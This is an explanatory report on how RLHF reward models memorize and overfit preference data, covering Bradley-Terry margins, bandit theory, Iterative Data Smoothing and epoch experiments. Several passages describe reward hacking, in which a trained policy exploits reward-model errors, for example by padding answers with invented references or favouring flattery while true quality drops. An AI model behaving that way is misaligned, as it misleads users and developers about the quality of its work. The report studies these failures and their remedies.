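# How reward models memorize and overfit preference data, and what policies learn to exploit

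## What a reward model is and how it can go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that should track how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human (or AI) comparisons of answers. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method suits goals that people recognize but cannot write down as a formula. Examples include writing a tactful reply or a good poem.

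A reward model's score is only a proxy for human judgment, learned from a limited number of comparisons. Where the two disagree, training pushes the policy toward what the score favors. It matters whether the disagreement comes from accidents of a small dataset, which would affect another reward model differently, or from errors shared by all reward models built the same way.

### From comparisons to a score

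A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected such pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. They hired labelers to pick the better of two summaries, which came from sources including the current policy, its starting version and the posters themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so a dataset with many pairs may still cover few prompts.

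A label carries little information. Some interfaces let labelers rate how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer is the one the labeler thought was better, but both may be wrong. Labelers also disagree with each other. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, they agreed about 73% of the time. Labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, which gives developers a reason to get as much as possible from each comparison.

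A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which turns a text into a long list of internal numbers. The language model's last layer converts these into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a linear layer that multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results. Stiennon and colleagues set the head's weights at random before training. The score usually comes from the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. The head is tiny, so most of what a reward model can detect in a text comes from pretraining, and two reward models built on the same language model start with the same strengths and blind spots.

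Training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The margin m is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is

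P = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

If two answers score 2.5 and 1.5, the margin is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. The reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. If the prediction is accurate, about 73 out of 100 labelers would pick that answer.

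| Margin | Predicted chance that people prefer the chosen answer | Loss | Push to widen the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is 1 − σ(m), the slope of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats this factor as a built-in emphasis on hard examples, because it shrinks once the model is confident. It is largest for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. It never reaches zero, so further training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly still widens the margin slightly.

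The loss depends only on differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to these differences. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, since both answers in a pair share the prompt. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, so developers have to test a reward model on pairs kept out of training and on what happens when a policy trains against it.

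An epoch is one full pass of training over the dataset. Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for one epoch, because training for several can overfit them.

### Training all the weights or a small add-on

Training can change every weight in the pretrained network (full fine-tuning), or it can freeze the network and train only a small add-on. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the add-on that most people now use, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA*. It freezes each d × k weight matrix W that it adapts and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, and its add-on with r = 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% as many.

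Fewer trainable weights leave less room for storing individual pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reviews earlier work on language models and finds near agreement that, at equal performance, a model trained with a small add-on memorizes less of its training data than a fully fine-tuned one. It can still memorize some pairs. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the add-on has enough capacity to match full fine-tuning on datasets of the size developers typically use after pretraining, but falls behind when the data exceed that capacity. That argument concerns models that write text, so it is only a loose guide to reward models. Still, a reward model that resists overfitting under LoRA may not do so when all its weights are trained, and experiments that differ in this respect are hard to compare directly.

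### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3, the user gets the second.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from the text it used to write, so developers subtract a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

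R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

Suppose the starting model would write a certain answer once in a million tries, and the policy now writes it once in a hundred. The ratio is 10,000, its natural logarithm is 9.2, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.92. The shift is worthwhile only if it gains more than 0.92 in score. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

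Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward, makes answers that score above the prediction more likely, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

A reward model is trained on answers from a fixed dataset, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning use its scores to decide which answers to favor. The highest-scoring answer among many probably scores well partly because it is good and partly because of an error in its favor. Searching more widely turns up larger errors.

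### Overfitting, memorization, spurious features and over-optimization

A reward model overfits when it gets better on its training pairs while getting worse on unseen pairs. For example, a model might correctly rank 75% of its training pairs and 70% of unseen pairs after one epoch, then 95% and 66% after three. Overfitting can also occur without a change in accuracy, because accuracy ignores the size of the margin. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1 point has a loss of 1.3, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 5 points has a loss of 5.0, so the loss on unseen pairs can rise while accuracy stays the same.

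A reward model memorizes a preference pair when it ranks the pair correctly because the pair was in its training data, not because it learned a rule that also covers unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues measure memorization as the model's probability for the correct ranking when the pair was in the training data, minus its probability when the pair was left out. Suppose a dataset has one question about a rare dialect word, and only one of the two answers translates it correctly. A model trained on the pair gives the correct ranking a probability of 95%, while a model trained without it can only guess, so it gives 50%. The memorization is 45 percentage points, and it does no harm because nothing else in the model had to get worse. Verhoeven and colleagues also note that memorization can improve a model's performance on unseen data. It becomes harmful when the memorized label is wrong, or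 when storing it shifts the scores of other answers.

A spurious feature is a property of an answer, such as length, that correlates with preference in the data but does not make the answer better. Reward models learn such features partly because each label records so little. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective covers only which answer won, not which of its qualities decided the choice, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar pairs. Suppose careful answers in a dataset tend to end with a list of references, and labelers choose them because they are careful. A reward model can lower its loss by scoring the list, and this also works on unseen pairs from the same source, because careful answers tend to end with references there too. The model has then learned a spurious feature without overfitting, and its held-out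 accuracy has gone up, so a developer who checks only that accuracy will miss the problem.

Over-optimization is the stage of the policy's training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in much the same way. In the example of the reference lists, the policy first learns to cite sources, which may well improve its answers. Later it pads every reply with invented references, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. People can't rate every answer at every step, so experimenters usually use a gold reward as a stand-in for true preference. Most often this is a larger reward model, which labels the training pairs and later scores the policy's answers.

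Lambert distinguishes overfitting, a gap between results on two sets of data for the same task, from over-optimization, a gap between the reward model's score and what people wanted. A policy can therefore over-optimize a reward model that never overfitted, as happened with the reference lists. An overfitted reward model also does little damage if the policy hardly changes. Overfitting can still make over-optimization start earlier, by adding errors that the policy can exploit. How much it contributes in practice has to be measured by experiment.

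### Chance errors and shared errors

An error in a reward model's score can have two kinds of origin. A chance error comes from few or noisy labels and changes when developers retrain the model. A shared error recurs in every reward model trained on the same labels or from the same pretrained model. For reward model number k one can write

score_k = true quality + shared error + chance error_k.

Lambert lists some related sources of error in reward models, including approximation error, where the model cannot fit the preferences, and estimation error, where it overfits in training. Which of these sources cause the familiar failures of chat models is, for Lambert, an open question. Estimation error is mostly due to chance, while approximation error is mostly shared across reward models. Labelers' habits add another shared error that neither term covers well. If labelers like flattery, for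 example, a reward model that fits their preferences perfectly will score flattery highly.

The distinction between chance errors and shared errors matters because a remedy can reduce one and leave the other unchanged. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one, averages out chance errors but not shared ones. If the chance errors are independent and have a typical size of 1, the average over four models has a typical chance error of 0.5, and the average over 16 models 0.25. Methods that treat an answer's score as unreliable when the reward models disagree also miss shared errors, because the models agree on them. More labels of the same kind shrink chance errors too, but they strengthen the learned preference for reference lists. To reduce shared errors, developers have to change something that the models have in common, for instance by adding pairs in which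 the worse answer has the references, or by starting from a different pretrained model. A KL penalty limits the exploitation of both kinds of error, but it also limits real improvement.

A labeler's mistake in a preference dataset is accidental, but every reward model trained on that dataset learns from it. Retraining with a new random initialization may not remove its effect, while collecting fresh labels probably will. If a developer has only one dataset, the mistake can behave like an error shared across models, and an ensemble trained on that dataset may miss it.

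One can also test for this distinction by training a policy against one reward model, then scoring its answers with a second one built from a different pretrained model and trained on separate labels. If the second model's scores are unremarkable, the policy was exploiting something peculiar to the first model or its data. If they are also high but people still find the answers worse, the two models share the error, and adding similar models to an ensemble would not have caught it.

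## Why repeated training on few comparisons distorts a reward, in theory

### A margin that never stops growing

The problem appears even in a dataset with a single preference pair. Let d be the margin, meaning the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. A larger d always lowers the loss, which reaches zero only when d is infinite, so d grows with every pass over the pair.

A simple calculation gives the speed. Suppose training moves d directly, in very small steps proportional to the slope of the loss. Then

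rate of change of d = 1 − σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^d).

If the two scores start out equal, the margin d satisfies d + e^d = t + 1, where t is the training time (the step size times the number of steps). The margin is about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. The model's predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is then 90%, 99% and 99.9%. One labeler's choice can't justify 99.9% confidence, and training on it again adds no evidence.

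Real reward models use the same weights to score many training pairs, but the margins can still grow without limit once the model ranks every pair correctly. Doubling all the weights in the scoring head then doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every pair. Only something outside the loss, such as a penalty on large weights or a decision to stop training, keeps the scores finite.

Training distorts the reward because, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, the loss assumes that people prefer the chosen answer with probability 1, even when it is only slightly better. With one label per pair, the best-fitting margin is therefore always infinite. Several labels for the same pair would help if the labelers disagreed. If eight out of ten people pick the first answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, and training settles there. But a few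 labelers may all agree by chance. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers an answer that 80% of people prefer. Three labelers will all pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the best-fitting margin is then infinite too.

One remedy is to add a KL term to the reward model's own training objective, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) does. The term resists further growth of the margin as the predicted probability nears 1, and the paper proves that the optimum is then finite.

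### Rising loss with unchanged accuracy

Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two answers, so the true margin is 1. A reward model trains on one label, which favors the first answer. If the model assigns the pair a margin of d, its expected loss on new labelers' judgments of the same pair is log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.269d.

| Margin d | Predicted preference | Expected loss on new labels | Accuracy on new labels |
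|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.66 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.86 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.35 | 73% |

The loss is lowest at the true margin. Beyond a margin of about 2.2, which the single-pair calculation reaches by t = 10, the model has a higher loss than one that gives every pair 50%. Its accuracy stays at 73% because it still ranks the same answer first. So a developer who sees the validation loss rise can't tell from that alone whether the model ranks answers worse or is just too confident.

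Large margins are also hard to estimate. Overestimating the preference probability by half a percentage point turns a true margin of 1 into an estimate of 1.03, but a true margin of 5 into an estimate of 6.4. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

### What inflated margins do to a policy

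Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so stretching all the margins for a prompt changes nothing. Reinforcement learning also uses their size. Under the KL penalty from the previous section, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

If the starting model writes two answers equally often and β = 1, a margin of 1 makes the policy write the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and a margin of 6.9 makes it do so about 1,000 times as often. With an infinite margin, the policy never writes the lower-scoring answer, however large β is. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, the penalty therefore constrains the policy less as the preferences in the data look more certain.

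They also suggest why RLHF often works anyway. Developers don't train reward models to the optimum, so the scores stay moderate and the penalty still constrains the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, lacks this protection. On this account, undertraining the reward model somewhat is useful, and extra epochs reduce that benefit.

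In these examples the label favored the better answer, so the policy became overconfident but still favored the right answer. The harm is greater when the only label favors the worse answer.

### A three-armed bandit

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies this case with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Each option, or arm, stands for one possible answer to a single prompt. The reward model is a table with one score per arm, and the policy sets how often each arm is chosen.

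Three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so arm 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3. Arm 1 wins about 731 of the comparisons with arm 2, and the fitted reward gap between those two arms is typically within 0.1 of the true value of 1.

Arms 1 and 3 are compared only once, like the single pair. With probability 0.73, arm 1 wins, and full training puts its reward infinitely far above arm 3's. That gap is wrong, but a policy trained on it still picks the best arm. With probability 0.27, arm 3 wins, and its fitted reward rises above arm 1's without limit. A policy that optimizes hard enough then always picks arm 3 and earns 0 instead of 1. The reward model overfits in both cases, but only the second leads to over-optimization.

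Like the labeler's mistake in the previous section, this is a chance error that an ensemble trained on the same data would miss, because full training on these 1,001 comparisons ranks arm 3 first whatever scores the table starts with.

Zhu and colleagues prove that for any fixed dataset size n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained reward model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, a fraction 1/n of comparisons is between arms 1 and 3. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that arm 3 wins it is at least 0.26, so the chance of both is at least 0.09. A corollary shows that, also with probability at least 0.09, the fully optimized policy loses at least 1 in true reward.

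A larger dataset does not help here, because the rare comparison's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones. The risk also rises with the number of rarely compared arms. If each of ten arms is compared with the best arm once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

The theorem shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Unlike the bandit's table of rewards, a language model's reward model shares weights across answers, so what it learns from other poems can counteract one misleading label about a poem. The bandit fits best if an arm stands for a kind of answer that the dataset rarely covers. Zhu and colleagues use it to represent data with about as many comparisons as quantities to learn, where some of those quantities get very little coverage.

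### Why stopping early protects rare answers

Developers commonly train reward models for one epoch, and Zhu and colleagues use the bandit to explain why this works. They prove that if all the arms start with the same reward and training takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset, the difference between any two arms' rewards is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses).

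In the unlucky case, where arm 3 wins its only comparison, the numbers are as follows.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical net wins | +461 | −462 | +1 |
| Fitted reward relative to arm 1, after full training | 0 | about −1 | +∞ |

After one step, arm 1 is far ahead. An arm's net wins can't exceed its number of comparisons, so one lucky result can't move a rare arm far from its starting score in that step. With longer training, the thousand comparisons stop changing the scores once the gap between arms 1 and 2 is right, but the single comparison keeps raising arm 3's score.

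Net wins are a crude measure of quality, though. Arm 2 ranks below arm 3 although they are equally good. A mediocre answer that is often compared with bad ones can have more net wins than an excellent answer with few comparisons. Stopping early thus replaces large errors on rare answers with a bias toward answers that the dataset covers heavily.

The theorem applies only loosely to real training because it describes one step on the full dataset, while an epoch usually has many steps. For example, 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 take 500 steps, and later batches update a model that earlier batches have already changed. In both cases, though, each pair contributes to only one update, so no single label can keep widening its own margin. The next section covers how many epochs real reward models can be trained for before they overfit.

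### Low error without a good policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, found that a policy can fail even when bounded weights keep the reward model's scores finite. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, so training only has to find the weights. This is like training the scoring head while freezing the rest of the network.

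Under these assumptions, the ordinary fit, which minimizes the usual loss, has an error on the kinds of comparisons in the dataset that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Yet the paper proves that there is a problem with only four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons the dataset has.

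Both results can hold because the error is measured only on feature differences that occur in the data. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and the two answers in every pair are equally long. The comparisons then determine the weight on accuracy but not on length. Such a reward model can rank every training pair correctly and still give a large bonus for length. The policy can vary length freely, so it will find that bonus. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that a reward model's scores away from the labeled data are learned rather than observed.

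An undetermined weight may vary between retrained models, unlike the misleading label in the bandit. The members of an ensemble will have different values for it if it comes from the random initialization, but they may all share the same value if it comes from the pretrained network.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimistic maximum likelihood. It has three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights in the usual way.
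2. Collect all the weights that remain plausible given the data. This set is wide in directions that the comparisons cover poorly.
3. Judge each policy by its lowest average reward over that set, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

In the length example, the plausible weights include ones that penalize length, so a pessimistic policy gains nothing by writing longer answers. In the four-answer problem, the pessimistic policy's loss falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√n, while the ordinary policy's loss stays at 0.1 or more. The guarantee requires the data to cover what the best policy does and the rewards to stay within known bounds. If good answers are rare in the dataset, pessimism also makes the policy less likely to give them.

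This theory does not carry over directly to language models, because most reward models change their internal features during training and a neural network has no simple set of plausible weights to search. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty partly serves the same purpose as pessimism, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover. Later experiments approximate pessimism with ensembles.

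### Iterative Data Smoothing

The 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues proposes a method that works with any neural network. Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) changes the labels as well as the model. Each pair starts with a label of 1 for the answer that people chose, and then every epoch does the following:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels.
2. Compute the model's predicted probability P that people prefer the chosen answer.
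3. Replace the old label y with (1 − b)·y + b·P, where b sets how fast labels change.

With b = 0.7, the value used in the neural-network tests, a pair whose recorded choice gets a 60% chance from the model is relabeled 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. At 95%, the new label is about 0.97. At 20%, it drops to 0.44, so the pair counts slightly against the answer the labeler chose. This may correct a mistake or erase a genuine but unusual preference.

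The method depends on how fast rewards change relative to labels. Rewards change faster for pairs that the dataset compares more often, while all labels change at the same rate. In the bandit test, which used a learning rate of 0.01, b of 0.001 and 60 comparisons, a pair with 50 comparisons moves its reward about eight times as fast as its labels, so the reward fits the data before the labels change much. A pair with one comparison moves its reward at a sixth of the speed of its label, so the label drifts toward one half before the reward can fit it, and the two scores stay close together.

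If IDS runs until nothing changes, all the rewards end up equal and everything learned from the data is lost, as Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix. They show that the fit is accurate once the reward has had time to settle, while the labels have still hardly moved. So IDS still needs a stopping time, although the exact choice may matter less than in ordinary training. They also tried a version that has the correct rewards as a resting point and gives pairs less weight when the model is unsure about them. In preliminary experiments, that version did worse and still overfitted.

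In the bandit test, with 10 and 20 arms, the ordinary and pessimistic fits both overfitted and led to over-optimization. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of pessimism to the unbounded rewards, because subtracting a finite amount from a score that grows without limit still leaves it too high. With IDS, the loss kept falling and the policy reached the best reward. They ran only one random seed, so the test is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a measure of how well the method works.

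The tests with neural networks used HH, a dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, also trained on HH, served as the gold reward and relabeled the pairs. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with IDS it kept falling. For each method, they then used PPO to train a policy of 125 million parameters against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the IDS one.

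Both policies trained against the best checkpoint, so IDS seems to do more than help choose when to stop training. Results on a second dataset, of summaries, support this. Accuracy barely dropped under ordinary training and the two methods' losses differed little, but the gap between the policies was still substantial. Held-out accuracy evidently did not measure everything about the reward model that affected the policy.

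Two details of the set-up make the result less general. Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which may partly explain why the loss curve was smooth. They also used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap between the policies.

More importantly for the origin of the errors, the gold reward model both supplied the labels and judged the result. The test therefore counted any human bias in that model as true quality and could not detect it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis attributes the errors to variance in the preference data and that bias may also contribute. In this report's terms, they model chance errors and leave out most shared ones. If labelers liked flattery, that preference would appear in thousands of pairs, and IDS would keep it for the same reason it keeps the gap between arms 1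 and 2.

### Reward collapse

Fitting every comparison also erases differences between prompts. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on reward collapse, in which a reward model late in training gives the same spread of scores to open-ended and closed-ended prompts.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and a labeler ranks three answers: 102, then 112, then 96. Only the first is right, so good scores would be one high and two low. For a second prompt, the labeler ranks three poems that are evenly spaced in quality. The loss depends only on the order of the answers, which has the same form for both prompts. If training can move each score freely, it raises the first score, lowers the third at the same speed and leaves the second halfway between them. The wrong answer 112 then gets the same middling score as the second-best poem.

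When a dataset has only one pair per prompt, under collapse the reward model scores every chosen answer above its rejected answer by the same margin. The policy then gets as much reward for a trivial improvement in style as for correcting a factual error.

The argument depends on the network being able to fit each answer separately, as it can once it memorizes the data. Earlier in training, the shared weights force it to rely on general patterns, which can reflect how much answers to a given prompt differ. Collapse is therefore mainly a risk of long training on small datasets. One proposed fix is to make the training objective depend on the prompt, so that open-ended and closed-ended questions get different spreads of rewards.

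### Margins and connected comparisons

A reward model's performance on unseen pairs depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, as well as how many. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives a guarantee that depends partly on the true margin, the real difference in score between two answers. A reward model still ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself.

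The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain scores on test answers. For any two candidate reward models, we can compute the ratio of how much their margins differ on the training comparisons to how much their scores differ on test answers. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio across all pairs. When it is low, two reward models can agree on almost all the training data and disagree widely on the test answers.

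When the reward is a table of scores, Pukdee and colleagues relate connectivity to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison network's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how well a network is connected. In the three-armed bandit, this eigenvalue is 0.5 if the comparisons split evenly between the two pairs, but only 0.0015 if they split 1,000 to 1. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, low connectivity means that the data contain little information about some combination of features, as with length in the earlier example.

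Their bound on accuracy can be written as

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where one may pick the k that gives the best bound. Complexity grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more data. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward model can represent the true scores.

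To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained scoring heads on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model whose weights they kept frozen. They trained each head on 10,000 pairs from one of four public datasets. They then tested every head on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, after a separate reward model had relabeled those pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
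|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (the HH data above) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets emphasize safety and connect poorly to UltraFeedback's general instructions. SHP beats them despite its smaller margins, and UltraFeedback, which has large margins and fairly high connectivity, does best. These results fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beats HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins in the table also come from the trained heads, whereas the theorem concerns true margins. Trained margins grow with repetition, so a large one may reflect overconfidence.

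The call for large margins and the advice in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* to compare answers of similar quality serve different goals. Widely separated answers are easier to put in the right order, while closely matched ones give a better estimate of how far apart they are. A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs both the right order and a good estimate of the gaps.

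Pukdee and colleagues also studied the case where no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then converges to the closest approximation that a single score per answer allows. In simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and by 6.6 points when they did not. More labels of the same kind can't remove the error that comes from the formula, and every reward model that uses the formula will share that error.

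## Training experiments on epochs and data size

According to the theory, each extra pass over the same comparisons makes a reward model more confident without giving it new evidence, but the theory doesn't predict how many passes it takes to start harming a large network. Early developers settled on one pass. Recent reports conflict. One developer described a collapse on the second pass, while another group found that a second pass often helps.

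### How one epoch became the rule

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built reward models from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained for a single epoch because they had little human data and expected to overfit it. In some runs, they kept collecting labels during policy training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a fresh scoring head and made one pass over all the labels collected so far, so no version of the reward model trained on a label more than once.

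Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both reward model and policy. They hoped that policy training would help the reward model stay strong enough to resist exploitation, and that sharing would save computation. Several attempts failed. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes (one prompt and one answer each), or at least 33 episodes per label. To keep the shared network scoring well during that much policy training, they had to train it on the labels for many epochs, which led to overfitting. They therefore kept the two networks separate.

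Ouyang and colleagues ran into overfitting within a single epoch while building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A labeler's ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and at first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each answer appears in eight pairs, which land in different batches. One epoch therefore updates the network on the same answer up to eight times, each time after it has already learned from the earlier pairs, which is a little like training on that answer for eight epochs.

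The 36 labels also contain less information than 36 independent labels could, because some follow from others. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking takes about 18.5 bits to record, compared with up to 36 bits for independent yes-or-no labels.

The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses. The 36 comparisons then contribute to a single update, and the network processes each answer only once. With 64 prompts per batch, one update could draw on up to 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly improved both accuracy and loss on validation data. Since the comparisons were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that repetition does harm, although grouping may also have changed the size and number of updates. Because accuracy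 improved too, the model trained on shuffled pairs must have ranked some pairs wrongly, not just been overconfident.

Even with grouping, training for several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its validation loss. Changing the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) by up to 50% made little difference. The validation prompts came from users who had contributed nothing to the training set, so memorizing a user's prompts could not improve the validation loss.

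The same project also gives a reason to be careful with validation loss, which can rise while a model improves. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models to imitate answers written by labelers, for 16 epochs. The models overfit on validation loss after the first epoch, but longer training still improved both their reward-model scores and their human ratings. The team chose the final versions by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. These models write text rather than score it, so the finding may not carry over to reward models.

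### A collapse and some modest gains

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model with 111 billion parameters, reports that reward models tend to memorize heavily and that a second epoch over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". It gives no figures for the collapse and does not say how Cohere measured it. To avoid the collapse, Cohere trained in two stages on data of different quality.

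| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 4 million lower-quality samples | About 350,000 high-quality samples |
| Source of labels | An ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preference, ensembles, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The labels are probabilities instead of wins and losses. In the second stage, pairs that Cohere considers gold-standard get a label of 0.999, and gold-standard ties get 0.5. If an ensemble's label contradicts the human one, the sample moves to the first stage. With a label of 0.999, the best-fitting margin is 6.9 instead of infinity, so the recipe also limits the margin growth that the theory predicts. The reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a widely used test. But the recipe avoids a second pass and also changes the labels, data quality and learning rate, so it is unclear how much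 the single pass contributed to the score.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a harder successor to the RewardBench benchmark. A reward model usually has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The final score averages six domains, such as math and factual accuracy. The researchers also trained 120 reward models and, for five recipes, compared one, two and three epochs.

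Most of these recipes start from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. GPT-4o labeled the 270,000 pairs in the Tulu data. The Skywork developers selected their 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

| Starting model | Data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
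| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
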